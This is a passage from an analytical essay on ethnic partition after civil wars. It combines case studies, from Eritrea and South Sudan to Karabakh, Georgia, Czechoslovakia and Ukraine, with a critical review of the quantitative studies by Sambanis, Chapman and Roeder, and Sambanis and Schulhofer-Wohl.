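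The war that followed killed an estimated 70,000 to 100,000 people. Each country also expelled tens of thousands of residents who came from the other. Ethiopia won the decisive battles in 2000, and in the Algiers Agreement that December both sides promised to accept the ruling of an independent boundary commission. According to Africa Confidential's *Abiy draws a line at Assab as Badme flares* (2026), the commission placed Badme in Eritrea in April 2002, but Ethiopia kept control of the town for years. Eritrea rejected the commission's award of another area, Egela, to Ethiopia and refused to work with Ethiopia on marking the border.

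The 1998 war between Eritrea and Ethiopia is evidence against leaving practical questions until after a separation. It is poor evidence that Ethiopians could not accept the loss of the territory, because neither government was trying to reverse Eritrea's independence. Chapman and Roeder expect a recognised border to give two governments less to argue about. Eritrea and Ethiopia had a recognised border in principle, but they still had to agree on its location, on money and on trade, and they had no common authority to settle disputes. Ethnic difference explains little of the conflict, since many people on both sides of the Badme front speak Tigrinya.

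The armies faced each other for eighteen years. In 2018 Ethiopia's new prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, accepted the boundary ruling and made peace with Eritrea, for which he won the Nobel Peace Prize. Both he and Eritrea's president, Isaias Afwerki, regarded the TPLF as an enemy. When war broke out between Abiy's government and the TPLF in November 2020, Eritrean troops fought on his side and killed many civilians in Tigray. Estimates of the total deaths from fighting, hunger and lack of medical care run to several hundred thousand.

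According to allAfrica's *Ethiopia-Eritrea Tensions Over Red Sea Port* (2026), the agreement that ended the large-scale fighting in November 2022 required the Tigrayan forces to disarm and foreign troops to leave. Eritrea, which had not signed it, soon distanced itself from Abiy and grew closer to its old enemy, the TPLF. On 23 September 2026, fighters allied with the TPLF began an offensive as part of a coalition seeking to overthrow Abiy. Government forces pushed them out of the regional capital, Mekelle, and back towards Eritrea. ABC News' *Eritrean soldiers entered northern Ethiopian towns, government-allied commander says* (2026) describes reports, which the Associated Press could not verify, of Eritrean soldiers inside Tigray. Eritrea denies supporting the TPLF. It broke off diplomatic relations after Ethiopia expelled ten Eritrean diplomats.

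allAfrica's *Ethiopia-Eritrea Border Clashes Raise Fears of Regional War* (2026) reports that Ethiopian artillery was firing towards homes near Badme by mid-November. One analyst in the article suggests that Abiy's government might want the town back to win over Tigrayans. Another thinks the government mainly wants to cut the supply lines between Eritrea and the rebels, but that a direct clash could lead Ethiopia to pursue all its objectives in Eritrea at once.

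Those objectives may include a port. Ethiopia has had no coast since 1993, and Abiy has repeatedly called this a threat to its existence. According to allAfrica's *'Stop Arming Ethiopia's Enemies'* (2026), he told parliament on 26 November that Ethiopia would not invade and wanted access to the sea through dialogue. He also said that Eritrea had rejected Ethiopian offers to extend its electricity supply, build roads and jointly develop ports. If Ethiopia did attack Assab, it would be fighting over a consequence of the partition its leaders accepted more than thirty years ago.

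Conflict between Ethiopia's government and Tigray, which stayed in the country as a self-governing region, has probably killed more people since 1993 than conflict between Ethiopia and Eritrea. That fits Chapman and Roeder's low opinion of autonomy. But Eritrean troops did some of the killing in Tigray, so the two conflicts are not separate tests of autonomy and independence.

### South Sudan

Southern rebels fought the Sudanese government from 1955 to 1972 and again from 1983 to 2005. The second war began as the government was dismantling the southern autonomy that had ended the first. About two million people died in the second war, mostly from hunger and disease. The 2005 peace agreement gave the south its own government and army, a share of the oil revenue, and a referendum after six years. In January 2011 almost 99 percent of voters chose independence, and South Sudan became a state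 that July.

Sudan and South Sudan separated without settling their border or the price of moving oil across it. The south gained about three quarters of Sudan's oil production, but the only pipelines ran north to the Red Sea. Sudan asked for about $36 a barrel in fees and charges, while the south offered less than one dollar for transit. In January 2012 South Sudan accused Sudan of stealing its oil and shut down its own production, which supplied about 98 percent of its government's revenue. In April its army seized the Heglig oilfield from Sudan and held it for ten days, and Sudan bombed areas across the border. The two governments agreed on fees that September, and the oil began to flow again in 2013.

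Oil may since have given Sudan and South Sudan a reason to avoid another war, because both earn money from the pipelines. South Sudanese troops returned to Heglig in December 2025, this time to protect the oil field under an arrangement with both sides in the Sudanese civil war that began in 2023.

Sudan and South Sudan have never settled the status of Abyei, a border district that the Ngok Dinka, who mostly favour the south, share with Misseriya herders from the north. Abyei was due to vote on its future in January 2011, but the parties could not agree whether the herders could vote. allAfrica's *Abyei* (2026) reports that clashes around a market there killed 124 people on 15 September 2026, and that drone strikes killed at least 30 more on 19 October. On 13 November the UN Security Council extended its peacekeepers' mandate there for another year, according to Alwihda Info's *Abyei : l'ONU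 prolonge l'UNISFA et durcit les exigences* (2026).

The new border also left some of the south's allies in Sudan. Tens of thousands of fighters from South Kordofan and Blue Nile, two regions that stayed in the north, had joined the southern rebels. The government moved to disarm them, and a new war began in South Kordofan in June 2011, a month before southern independence. Much like the minority in the earlier bargaining example, the fighters had to choose between keeping their weapons and trusting a government they had just fought.

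South Sudan's worst war, however, was among southerners. Its president, Salva Kiir, is a Dinka, and his main rival, Riek Machar, is a Nuer. These are the country's two largest ethnic groups. In July 2013 Kiir dismissed Machar as vice-president, and in December fighting broke out between soldiers in the capital, Juba. Government forces killed Nuer civilians there, and Nuer fighters killed Dinka and others elsewhere. A peace deal in 2015 collapsed within a year, and a second followed in 2018. Huon (2026) reports in *As South Sudan Plans for Elections, a Town Counts the Cost* that the war led to an estimated 400,000 deaths.

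The division between the two leaders was much older than the state. In 1991 Machar broke with the southern rebel leader, John Garang, and his forces killed about 2,000 people, mostly Dinka civilians, around the town of Bor. Machar demanded independence, while Garang's official aim was a reformed, united Sudan. Yet Machar later took weapons from the Sudanese government and signed a separate peace with it. He rejoined the main rebel movement only in 2002. The prospect of a referendum then gave the southern factions a strong reason to stay together, because a new war among them could have given Sudan an excuse to cancel the vote. Kiir also used oil money to bring rival militias into the army.

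After the vote, southern leaders no longer needed each other to win independence, and they had a state and its oil revenue to fight over. The 2012 oil shutdown had also left Kiir with less money to keep rival commanders loyal. This supports Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl's warning about new divisions after a separation, but opposition to Khartoum had never fully united the south, and Khartoum had at times armed one southern faction against another.

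The second war with the north killed roughly 90,000 people a year and the civil war in South Sudan about 80,000 a year, but both figures are too rough for the difference to show much about whether the south would have been better off inside Sudan. Independence may well have prevented a third war with the north, but it did not end mass killing in the south. The choice of time limit also matters. The civil war began 29 months after independence, just outside Chapman and Roeder's two-year window, although the fighting at Heglig and in South Kordofan fell inside it.

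South Sudan's attempt to end the war through power sharing has also broken down. Kiir and Machar formed a unity government in 2020. Fighting between their forces escalated in early 2025, and that March the government put Machar under house arrest. He is on trial for treason and murder, charges he denies. In March 2026 the army gave civilians and aid workers 72 hours to leave the opposition-held town of Akobo, and more than 100,000 people crossed into Ethiopia, as Huon describes. Opposition forces retook the town in April.

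A caretaker administration replaced South Sudan's unity government in September. ABC News' *South Sudan postpones first national elections again, to February 2027* (2026) reports that the first elections since independence are now scheduled for 11 February. The United Nations had warned that a vote could set off widespread conflict, according to RFI's *South Sudan Postpones First National Elections Until February* (2026). In *Remarks by Anita Kiki Gbeho* (2026), the head of the UN mission told the Security Council on 10 November that the country had not returned to war on the earlier scale. She said clashes between the main signatories of the peace deal had generally become less frequent, but the numbers of people killed, injured and displaced had risen during the year.

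### Nagorno-Karabakh

The Soviet Union consisted of fifteen republics, some of which contained autonomous regions for smaller nationalities. When it broke up in 1991, other countries recognised the republics as states within their existing borders. They did not recognise the autonomous regions, even those that had already declared independence. In the Caucasus, three of these regions won wars against the republics that contained them and then spent years as de facto states.

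Nagorno-Karabakh was a mostly Armenian region inside Azerbaijan. In 1988 its assembly asked to join Armenia, and violence between Armenians and Azerbaijanis spread through both republics. The fighting grew into a full war as Soviet power collapsed. By the ceasefire of May 1994, about 30,000 people had died, and Armenian forces held most of the region and all or part of seven surrounding districts. More than half a million Azerbaijanis had fled the captured territory, and several hundred thousand Armenians had left the rest of Azerbaijan.

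Armenians and Azerbaijanis were almost completely separated, and the front ran partly along mountains. By Kaufmann's argument, this should have made peace likely. There was no large-scale war for 26 years, although skirmishes continued and four days of fighting in April 2016 killed about 200 people. But no state recognised Nagorno-Karabakh, not even Armenia. Azerbaijan wanted the land back, and its displaced citizens wanted to go home. Their absence from Armenian-held territory removed any fear of a massacre there, but their displacement was a grievance that no Azerbaijani government could easily drop.

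Azerbaijan grew much stronger, using its oil and gas income to buy weapons, including Israeli and Turkish drones, that Armenia could not match. In September 2020 it attacked with Turkey's support. About 7,000 people, mostly soldiers, died in 44 days. Azerbaijan recovered the districts surrounding Nagorno-Karabakh and part of Nagorno-Karabakh itself. Russia negotiated a ceasefire and sent about 2,000 peacekeepers to protect the Armenians who remained.

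Russian peacekeepers did not stop Azerbaijan from closing the only road from Nagorno-Karabakh to Armenia in December 2022. After nine months of worsening shortages, Azerbaijan attacked again on 19 September 2023. Russia was by then fighting in Ukraine, and its peacekeepers did not resist the attack. The local Armenian forces surrendered within a day, after several hundred deaths. More than 100,000 Armenians, nearly the whole population, fled to Armenia in little more than a week. The peacekeepers left the following year.

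Karabakh, like South Vietnam, fell once its protector would no longer fight for it. In Northern Cyprus, by contrast, the Turkish army has stayed. Chapman and Roeder would argue that recognition might have helped the Karabakh Armenians, because attacking a recognised state would have been more politically damaging. That is plausible, although recognition did not protect Ukraine. The military balance more obviously explains the timing, since Azerbaijan had the same legal claim in 1994 as in 2020.

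Armenia and Azerbaijan have since moved closer to peace. In August 2025, their foreign ministers initialled a treaty in Washington in which each country would recognise the other's territory. They also agreed on a transport route across southern Armenia to connect Azerbaijan with its separate territory of Nakhchivan. Azerbaijan refused to sign the treaty until Armenia removed from its constitution what Azerbaijan considered a claim to Nagorno-Karabakh. At the end of 2025, the Armenian government was planning a 2027 referendum on a new constitution. If the peace lasts, it will have come after Azerbaijan ended a de facto partition by force and the people the partition was supposed to protect fled.

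### Abkhazia and South Ossetia

Abkhazia, on Georgia's Black Sea coast, had about 525,000 people in 1989, of whom about 46 percent were Georgian and only 18 percent Abkhaz. War began in August 1992, when Georgian troops entered the region. With help from Russia and volunteers from across the mountains, the Abkhaz drove them out in September 1993. Around 10,000 people died, and more than 200,000 Georgians fled or were expelled. Johnson, who did field research on migration and violence in this war, concludes that separating the two groups did not end it.

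Tens of thousands of Georgians later returned to the southern district of Gali, just inside Abkhazia. In May 1998, fighting between Georgian guerrillas and Abkhaz forces drove most of them out again. Russian peacekeepers stationed along the nearby ceasefire line did not prevent it.

In South Ossetia, about two thirds of the roughly 100,000 inhabitants were Ossetians and most of the rest were Georgians. A war there in 1991 and 1992 killed about a thousand people. Afterwards Georgian and Ossetian villages still lay next to each other, often under different authorities, and Russian, Georgian and Ossetian soldiers shared peacekeeping duties. The arrangement worked fairly well for twelve years. People from both groups traded at a large market beside the ceasefire line, and much of the trade was in smuggled goods.

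In 2004 Georgia's new president, Mikheil Saakashvili, closed the market as part of a campaign to end smuggling and regain South Ossetia. Shooting resumed within weeks. Russia gave passports to most of the inhabitants and increased its support for the separatist government. After days of clashes, Georgia shelled the regional capital, Tskhinvali, on the night of 7 August 2008. Russia sent in its army, defeated Georgia in five days and advanced well beyond the region. About 850 people died. An inquiry for the European Union found that the Georgian attack had no legal justification but followed years of provocation, and that much of Russia's response was also illegal. Ossetian fighters burned Georgian villages, and some 20,000 Georgians have been unable to return.

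The villages were as mixed in the quiet years as in 2004, so mixed settlement alone cannot explain why the violence returned. Government policy, however, had changed in both Georgia and Russia. Mixed settlement did make escalation easier, because each side had villages within range of the other's guns.

Russia recognised Abkhazia and South Ossetia as states in August 2008, after its war with Georgia, and only a handful of other countries followed. By Chapman and Roeder's test, Russia's recognition alone made both de jure partitions. Russian troops seem to explain the peace since then better than recognition does. Russia has kept thousands of them in both territories, and Georgia has no realistic chance of defeating them. At the end of 2025 Georgia still claimed both, and neither had seen another war. Russian and local guards have fenced off parts of the South Ossetian line and regularly detain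 Georgians who cross it, a few of whom have died.

### Czechoslovakia

The Czechs and Slovaks separated without violence. Elections in June 1992 brought Václav Klaus to power in the Czech lands and Vladimír Mečiar in Slovakia. Klaus wanted rapid market reforms under a strong federal government, while Mečiar wanted slower reforms and much more independence for Slovakia. They could not agree on a common government and decided that summer to divide the country. They never held a referendum, and polls suggested that most people in both republics would have voted against a split. The federation ended on 1 January 1993.

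The Czech and Slovak republics already had a border, which followed an old boundary with Hungary and needed only minor changes. They divided most federal property, including the army's equipment, two to one, because there were about twice as many Czechs as Slovaks. Buildings and other fixed property went to the republic where they stood. The common currency lasted less than six weeks because people moved their money to Czech banks, and a dispute over Slovak gold in the Czech central bank took until 2000 to settle. But neither government threatened to use force, and both countries joined the European Union in 2004.

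The division of Czechoslovakia left few Czechs or Slovaks in the other's state. Slovaks were about 3 percent of the population in the Czech lands, and Czechs were about 1 percent in Slovakia. Hungarians made up more than 10 percent of Slovakia's population, and their treatment caused friction with Hungary, but they had not been a party to the dispute between Czechs and Slovaks. The Czech lands had been much more mixed before Czechoslovakia expelled nearly three million Germans after the Second World War, so even this peaceful partition took place in a country that earlier violence had made more uniform.

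### The Soviet break-up and Russia's war on Ukraine

The end of the Soviet Union in December 1991 also looked like a success at first. The leaders of Russia, Ukraine and Belarus declared it dissolved, and most of the other republics joined them in accepting the existing borders. More than 90 percent of Ukrainian voters, and a narrow majority of those in Crimea, had just chosen independence. Several of the new states, including Georgia and Azerbaijan, had internal wars, but Russia and Ukraine settled their early disputes by negotiation. In 1997 they divided the Soviet Black Sea Fleet, and Russia confirmed Ukraine's borders in a treaty.

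That peace ended in 2014. After mass protests, Ukraine's parliament removed President Viktor Yanukovych, who had turned away from an agreement with the European Union. Russian troops seized Crimea, which Russia annexed in March. Russia then armed separatists in the eastern Donbas region and at times sent its own soldiers. About 14,000 people died there by the end of 2021. Two ceasefire agreements would have given the separatist areas special status inside Ukraine, but the parties never agreed on who had to act first.

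Russia launched a full-scale invasion on 24 February 2022. It failed to take Kyiv, and that September it declared the annexation of four more Ukrainian regions, none of which it fully controlled. By the end of 2025 several hundred thousand soldiers had died, according to most outside estimates, and the UN had confirmed the deaths of about 15,000 civilians. Russia then held about a fifth of Ukraine, and talks led by the United States had not produced a ceasefire.

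In the last Soviet census, about 11 million people in Ukraine called themselves Russians. Russian President Vladimir Putin said he was protecting Russian speakers in the Donbas, but Russians were a larger share of the population in Kazakhstan and Latvia than in Ukraine, and Russia has not invaded either. Latvia has belonged to NATO since 2004, and Kazakhstan has stayed on fairly good terms with Russia. Ukraine had no ally bound to defend it and was moving closer to the West. Putin also argued in a July 2021 essay that Russians and Ukrainians were one people, which suggests that protecting a minority was not his only aim.

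### What Czechoslovakia had that the others lacked

Czechoslovakia split along an agreed line, with few minorities left on either side and no war beforehand. Each of the other separations lacked at least one of these advantages.

| Separation | War beforehand | Line agreed by both sides | People left on the other side | War between the two sides since |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czechs and Slovaks, 1993 | No | Yes | Few | None |
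| Russia and Ukraine, 1991 | No | Yes | About 11 million Russians in Ukraine | Since 2014 |
| Ethiopia and Eritrea, 1993 | Thirty years | Only in principle | Tens of thousands of Eritreans in Ethiopia | 1998–2000 |
| Sudan and South Sudan, 2011 | Two long wars | No, several areas in dispute | Many southerners and their allies in Sudan | Border fighting in 2012 |
| Azerbaijan and Nagorno-Karabakh, 1994 | About six years | No, only a ceasefire line | Almost none | 2020 and 2023 |

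None of the three advantages was enough by itself. Russia and Ukraine had an agreed line and no earlier war between them, and the Karabakh front had almost no minorities on either side. Five cases are too few to show which advantage mattered most, and they differ in other ways. Czechs and Slovaks both wanted to join the European Union and NATO, and neither government wanted the other's land, which may have mattered more than anything in the table.

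Studies of whether war recurs after partition exclude Czechoslovakia because it had no war before it split. Including it would overstate how well partition prevents war, since Czechs and Slovaks would almost certainly have stayed at peace in a common state. But the same rule also excludes the separation of Russia and Ukraine, which was peaceful for more than twenty years and then led to the largest war in Europe since 1945.

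## What comparisons across all civil wars show

Five separations are too few to show how often partition works, and anyone can pick Bangladesh or Eritrea to suit an argument. Political scientists have tried to avoid these problems by comparing partitions with the other ways civil wars have ended since the Second World War. Much of the disagreement between Sambanis (2000), Chapman and Roeder (2007), and Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl (2009) results from how they coded a few cases, which means how they recorded complicated events as data, such as 1 for partition and 0 for no partition.

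### Sambanis's 125 wars

Sambanis classified 21 of his 125 wars as leading to partition. Before any statistical adjustment, violence came back about as often after partition as after other outcomes:

| Time since the war | War returned after partition | War returned after other outcomes | War or lesser violence after partition | War or lesser violence after other outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two years | 5 of 21 | 27 of 104 | 10 of 21 | 56 of 104 |
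| Five years | 5 of 19 | 24 of 95 | 9 of 19 | 48 of 95 |

Partition tended to follow bloodier wars, so these counts could hide a benefit. Sambanis therefore used regression models to compare partitioned countries with others that had similar incomes, armies and ethnic diversity, and whose wars had similar death tolls, lengths and outcomes. He estimated that partition raised the chance of another war within two years by about 3 percentage points after ethnic wars, but lowered it by about 9 points when he included all civil wars. Neither estimate was close to statistically significant, which by convention requires that chance alone would produce a result at least as large less than 5 percent of the time.

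How a war ended seemed to matter more. After ethnic wars, the chance of avoiding another war was 12 percentage points higher with a peace treaty than with an informal truce.

Some of Sambanis's results depend on very few cases. Without Chechnya, his negative estimate for ethnic wars turns positive, though it is still not significant. He counted Chechnya as a return to war within two years, but Russia's second war there began in 1999, about three years after the ceasefire of August 1996. He also found that partition did significantly better after ideological wars, but there were only three such partitions, in Korea, Taiwan and Vietnam. The Vietnamese war in his data ended with the North's conquest in 1975, so one of the three successes was the end of a partition.

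Sambanis found weak evidence that partition reduces violence short of war. In one model, partition raised the chance of two years without such violence by 26 percentage points. When his measure of a war's human toll counted deaths but not displaced people, the figure fell to about 10 points. The drop is not surprising, because displacement is often part of partition and a model can't easily separate the two.

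He also could not settle whether partition makes countries more democratic. After ethnic wars, partitioned countries scored about six points higher on a 20-point scale, but the scores covered only recognised states, which excluded governments like Northern Cyprus's. Chapman and Roeder later estimated scores for unrecognised governments too, and still found that democracy rose most after de jure partition. But they measured this after only two years, and their cases include the separation of Eritrea, which has never held a national election.

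Sambanis concluded that partition may be, on average, "an impossible solution to ethnic civil war", but his data do not support so strong a claim. They show that partition did about as well as other outcomes, which is a good argument against it only because it also usually drives people from their homes. He also suggested combining large ethnic groups in bigger states instead of separating them, but acknowledged that diversity had no statistically significant effect on renewed war in his data.

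### Seven partitions and one large coefficient

Chapman and Roeder objected that this approach mixed different settlements and different wars. They studied only the 72 wars that they described as wars of nationalism and separated de jure from de facto partitions, as their institutional model required. That left seven de jure partitions: Pakistan from India, Israel from Palestine, Bangladesh from Pakistan, Namibia from South Africa, Eritrea from Ethiopia, and Bosnia and Croatia from Yugoslavia. Only the partition of Palestine failed within two years.

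Their main model estimates how likely the parties to a war were to avoid any renewed violence with each other for two years. It compares each type of settlement with a unitary state, controlling for the war's length and deadliness, the country's income and army, and whether peacekeepers were present. The coefficient for de jure partition is 2.434 on the model's internal scale. The equivalent change in percentage points depends on how likely peace was to begin with.

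In Chapman and Roeder's data, 37 percent of unitary states stayed peaceful after a civil war. Where a unitary state would have had that chance of peace, their model puts the chance at about 98 percent after a de jure partition and 69 percent after a de facto one. The estimate is very imprecise because there are so few cases. The 95 percent confidence interval for de jure partition runs from about 64 percent to almost 100, but even the low end is far above 37 percent. The result also held when they added back the ideological wars.

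It is less clear that international recognition made the difference. Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl tested the comparison that matters most to a theory about recognition, whether the coefficients for de jure and de facto partition differed. They got a p-value of 0.07, meaning that chance would produce a gap at least that large about 7 percent of the time if there were no real difference. De jure partition clearly did better than unitary states in this model and de facto partition did not, but that isn't enough to show that de jure partition did better than de facto partition.

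### New states and their neighbours

Because seven cases were a thin basis for a conclusion, Chapman and Roeder also looked at partitions that had not followed civil wars. They counted 144 states with more than 250,000 people that were founded between 1900 and 2002. Partition created 46 of them and decolonisation most of the rest. For states founded since 1955, they could check for later ethnic war or genocide. Among those free of such violence at independence, it broke out in 20 percent of the states created by partition and 22 percent of the others.

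After adjusting for income, population and other risks, they estimated that violence broke out about one and a half times as fast in states created by partition as in other new states. The difference was not statistically significant, which they took as evidence against the sceptics. But the margin of error runs from about a third of the rate in other new states to seven times that rate. Their test also leaves out states that were already violent when they were created, which were more common after partition (4 of 27) than after other routes to independence (2 of 69). And it compares partitioned countries mainly with former colonies, although the practical alternative to partition is usually to keep a country together.

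Chapman and Roeder also tested whether partition turns civil wars into international ones. They used almost 40,000 observations of pairs of countries from 1886 to 1992 to see whether states that had once belonged to the same country were more likely to threaten or use force against each other. The coefficient was 0.210 in the broadest version. It rose to 0.528 when they looked only at the first 25 years after independence, and to 0.702 when they also assigned each new state to the one country that had ruled its core region. The last figure implies roughly double the odds of a dispute, with a p-value of about 0.08. Chapman and Roeder concluded that successor states were no more likely to fight each other than other states were, but the estimate grew each time the test came closer to the question, which suggests that their risk of conflict may be higher.

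They also adjusted for whether two countries share a border. That makes sense for testing whether successor states quarrel more than other neighbours do. But partition created the border between them, so the adjustment removes some of the danger that the new border brings from the estimated effect of partition.

The data end in 1992, so they exclude the war between Eritrea and Ethiopia and almost all relations among the successor states of the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia. Newer data would include Russia's invasions of Georgia and Ukraine, but also many peaceful pairs of states. The fifteen former Soviet republics alone form 105 pairs, most of which have never fought.

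### Renewed war or any renewed violence

Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl reproduced the coefficient of 2.434, then changed one thing at a time. When they measured only whether full-scale war had returned, the coefficient fell to 1.347 and was no longer statistically significant.

Of the 72 settlements, seven were de jure partitions. War returned after one of the seven (14 percent) and after 15 of the other 65 (23 percent). Violence of any kind returned after only the same partition, but after roughly three in five of the other settlements. Most of the apparent benefit of de jure partition was therefore in preventing violence short of war.

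Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl see this as a problem for the institutional theory, which claims that partition makes conflicts harder to escalate. If that were right, they say, partition should prevent wars as well as smaller clashes. But their result doesn't show that partition fails to prevent wars, because the margin of error around their estimate of 1.347 runs from about −0.5 to 3.2, which includes both no effect and the original estimate of 2.434. Preventing smaller clashes is also worth something, even without stronger evidence about wars.

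Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl also objected to the choice of wars. Chapman and Roeder's theory concerns groups that want a state of their own, but their 72 cases included wars such as the Algerian government's fight with Islamists, which began in 1992. Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl counted only 39 of the 72 as wars over self-determination. In those 39, the coefficient was 1.652 and not significant. When they redrew the sample at random many times to see how much the result varied, the range was −3.16 to 7.74, which on this scale is compatible with partition almost guaranteeing peace or almost guaranteeing violence.

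### The coding of Croatia

Recoding one country, Croatia, weakened the 2.434 result as much as changing the outcome did. Croatia declared independence from Yugoslavia in June 1991 and fought the Yugoslav army and local Serb forces. When a ceasefire took hold in January 1992, Serbs held more than a quarter of the country, including the region of Krajina. The European Community recognised Croatia that month. Smaller battles continued until 1995, when the Croatian army retook Krajina. Most of the Serbs there fled, but the international border did not move.

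Chapman and Roeder and Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl both divide these events into two wars, but they classify the settlements differently:

| | Chapman and Roeder | Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl |
|---|---|---|
| Settlement of 1991–92 | De facto partition, which failed | De jure partition, which failed |
| Settlement of 1995 | De jure partition, which held | No partition; peace held |
| De jure partitions that failed | 1 of 7 | 2 of 7 |
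| Coefficient for de jure partition | 2.434 | 1.373 |

In the example of a war with a 37 percent chance of peace under a unitary state, the recoding lowers the predicted chance of peace after de jure partition from 98 percent to about 85 percent. The effect of partition is still barely significant in this model, but it loses significance in a second model, which distinguishes full peace, minor violence and war.

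Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl have the better argument about Croatia in 1995, because no new state appeared that year and peace followed a reconquest. Croatia had already met Chapman and Roeder's own test for a recognised state in 1992, when Britain and France recognised it with the rest of the European Community. But Sambanis himself had listed both Croatian settlements as partitions in 2000, and Chapman and Roeder only sorted them into legal categories.

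It is harder to decide whether the war in Croatia ended in January 1992. The Krajina Serbs had fought alongside the Yugoslav army in 1991 and still held their territory after the ceasefire, so the war may only have paused. Johnson excluded the 1992 partition largely for this reason, citing battles that continued into 1993 and 1995. Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl, who count fighting against a new government as a new war, reply that the first war was about Croatia leaving Yugoslavia, while the later fighting was mainly between Croatia and the Krajina Serbs' own army, over the Serbs' attempt to leave Croatia.

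The fighting in Croatia can reasonably be counted as one war or two, but Chapman and Roeder's version, which counts two and assigns the partition to the second, is hard to defend. If there was only one war, from 1991 to 1995, as Johnson argues, it ended with an independent Croatia that has been at peace ever since. It would then count as a success for de jure partition, and the failure rate would go back to one in seven. If there were two wars, partition failed in the first, and the peace after the second did not result from a new partition.

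Croatia is a poor argument for partition on either reading. When it became independent from Yugoslavia, it still had a Serb minority that feared the new government and fought it. Peace came only after most of that minority had left.

### A larger data set and two lists of partitions

Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl then built their own data set of 145 civil wars from 1945 to 1999. They used two lists of partitions to avoid relying on one definition. The strict list has 12 cases that most scholars would accept, such as Bangladesh, Eritrea and Northern Cyprus. The lenient list has 22 and adds disputed ones, such as Kashmir and Namibia.

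In their main models, partition had no significant effect on whether war returned within two years. The estimates were negative with the strict list and positive with the lenient one. War was less likely to return in countries with higher incomes and faster growth after the war, and more likely in those that depended on raw material exports.

They also found that war was more likely to return in ethnically diverse countries. This would favour partition only where a new border makes countries less diverse, which it doesn't always do. In one data set they cite, two people chosen at random would belong to different ethnic groups 76 percent of the time in Ethiopia and 65 percent of the time in Eritrea. Bangladesh was a clearer case of reduced diversity, at 22 percent compared with 53 percent in Pakistan.

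Their results for violence short of war are closer to Chapman and Roeder's than the rest of the article suggests. Partition was associated with less renewed violence with both lists, for all wars and for ethnic wars alone. None of the four estimates is significant at the usual level, and the article describes the largest as unstable. But Sambanis had found a similar pattern in 2000. These studies share many of the same wars, so they don't independently confirm each other. Still, the evidence that partition reduces low-level violence is slightly stronger than the evidence that it prevents wars.

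### Matching partitions with similar wars

A regression assumes that each factor works in a fairly simple way across very different countries. To rely less on this assumption, Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl also used matching. Suppose a partition followed an ethnic war that killed 50,000 people in a poor country where peacekeepers then arrived. A researcher would look for a country that had a similar war but stayed whole, and use what happened there to estimate what would have happened without partition. The researcher would repeat this for every partition and average the differences to estimate the effect in the countries that were divided. In practice, a computer searches for the set of matches that makes the divided and undivided countries most alike overall.

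With the strict list of 12 cases, partitioned countries avoided another war 33 percentage points less often than their matches did (an estimate of −0.33, p = 0.07), a difference of about four cases. With the lenient list and only ethnic wars, the estimate shrank to −0.17 (p = 0.23). The same method applied to Chapman and Roeder's data gave an estimate of +0.29, or about two cases in seven, which was not significant.

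Whether partition appears to help or hurt therefore depends on which list of partitions and which outcome the researcher uses. Better matching would not fix this, because some of the strict partitions have no similar war without a partition to be compared with.

The −0.33 is the most worrying number in the debate for advocates of partition, but it deserves about as much weight as the 0.702 for disputes between successor states, because both suggest harm and both narrowly miss the usual threshold for statistical significance. Chapman and Roeder treated the 0.702 as a failure to support partition's critics, while Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl treated the −0.33 as strengthening the case against partition.

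### Why "no significant effect" does not mean "no effect"

Sambanis's data include only 21 partitions, so a simple comparison could easily miss a large benefit. War returned within two years after 27 of the 104 wars that did not lead to partition, or 26 percent. The difference between the two groups would be statistically significant in partition's favor only if war had returned after no more than one of the 21 partitions. Even if partition halved the risk to 13 percent, the comparison would detect the benefit only about one time in five.

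The published margins of error are correspondingly wide. Sambanis's estimate for ethnic wars is −3 percentage points, but the true figure could be anywhere from −37 to +30. In Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl's main model with the strict list, partition could cut the odds of avoiding another war to a twentieth or quadruple them. Both results count against the claim that partition has reliably kept the peace, but neither shows that it makes no difference.

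The two-year limit makes a benefit from partition harder to detect. In the 2009 data, war returned within two years after only 4 of 49 secessionist wars, so even a perfect settlement could have prevented only those four. Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl therefore did not run their model on secessionist wars alone, although these are the wars in which people most often propose partition. They checked longer periods in their full data set and found no significant benefit there either.

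### Unlike cases under one label

The studies also disagree because they cover partly different cases. Only Bangladesh, Eritrea and Croatia are on both Chapman and Roeder's list of seven partitions and Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl's strict list of 12, and the two teams count different settlements in Croatia. Nine of the 12 strict partitions were de facto when their wars ended, so a poor result for that group is weak evidence on whether international recognition helps. Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl reported that their main conclusion held when they left out the de facto cases, but so few partitions remain that this was always likely.

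Averaging such different cases can hide opposite effects. If recognition made some partitions safer while stranded minorities made others more dangerous, the average effect could be close to zero. Splitting the list into smaller groups would reveal this in principle, but each group would contain only a handful of cases, a problem Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl ran into when they tried it.

Even the 12 strict cases provide fewer than 12 independent pieces of evidence, because seven came from the break-up of the Soviet Union or Yugoslavia, where the wars had common causes and often involved the same outside powers. Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl allowed for this when calculating their margins of error, but that adjustment doesn't add independent evidence.

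The models also cannot fully separate the effect of partition from that of outside armies. They include a variable for the presence of peacekeepers, but that is a poor measure of the Turkish garrison in Cyprus or Russian troops in Abkhazia, which were there to protect one side.

Adjusting for economic growth can also hide harm from partition. The 2009 models compare countries whose economies grew at similar rates in the year after the war, but partitioned countries grew much more slowly than others. If partition damaged their economies and this made another war more likely, the estimated effect of partition would leave out that added risk.

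More recent wars would add cases but also new coding problems. Southern Sudan, for example, had six years of autonomy between the end of its war with the north and its independence. A study that checked for renewed war two years after the fighting ended would record a success for autonomy and leave out the partition.

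## Whether complete separation of peoples makes the difference

Sambanis, like Chapman and Roeder after him, compared settlements by whether they created a new border. In 2008 Johnson objected that this does not test Kaufmann's proposal, which was to move hostile groups apart. A new border can leave the groups as mixed as before, so evidence that borders fail to prevent war does not refute that proposal. Sambanis's definition of partition did mention demographic change, but he recorded only whether each war ended in partition. So Bangladesh, where the border separated the two sides almost completely, counted the same as Moldova, where large minorities stayed on both sides. Alexander Downes had made a similar criticism in 2001.

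### Johnson's index

Johnson created the Postpartition Ethnic Homogeneity Index (PEHI) to measure how far a partition separated the warring groups. It uses the minority's percentage share of the original state, its share of the rump state after partition, and the old majority's share of the new state.

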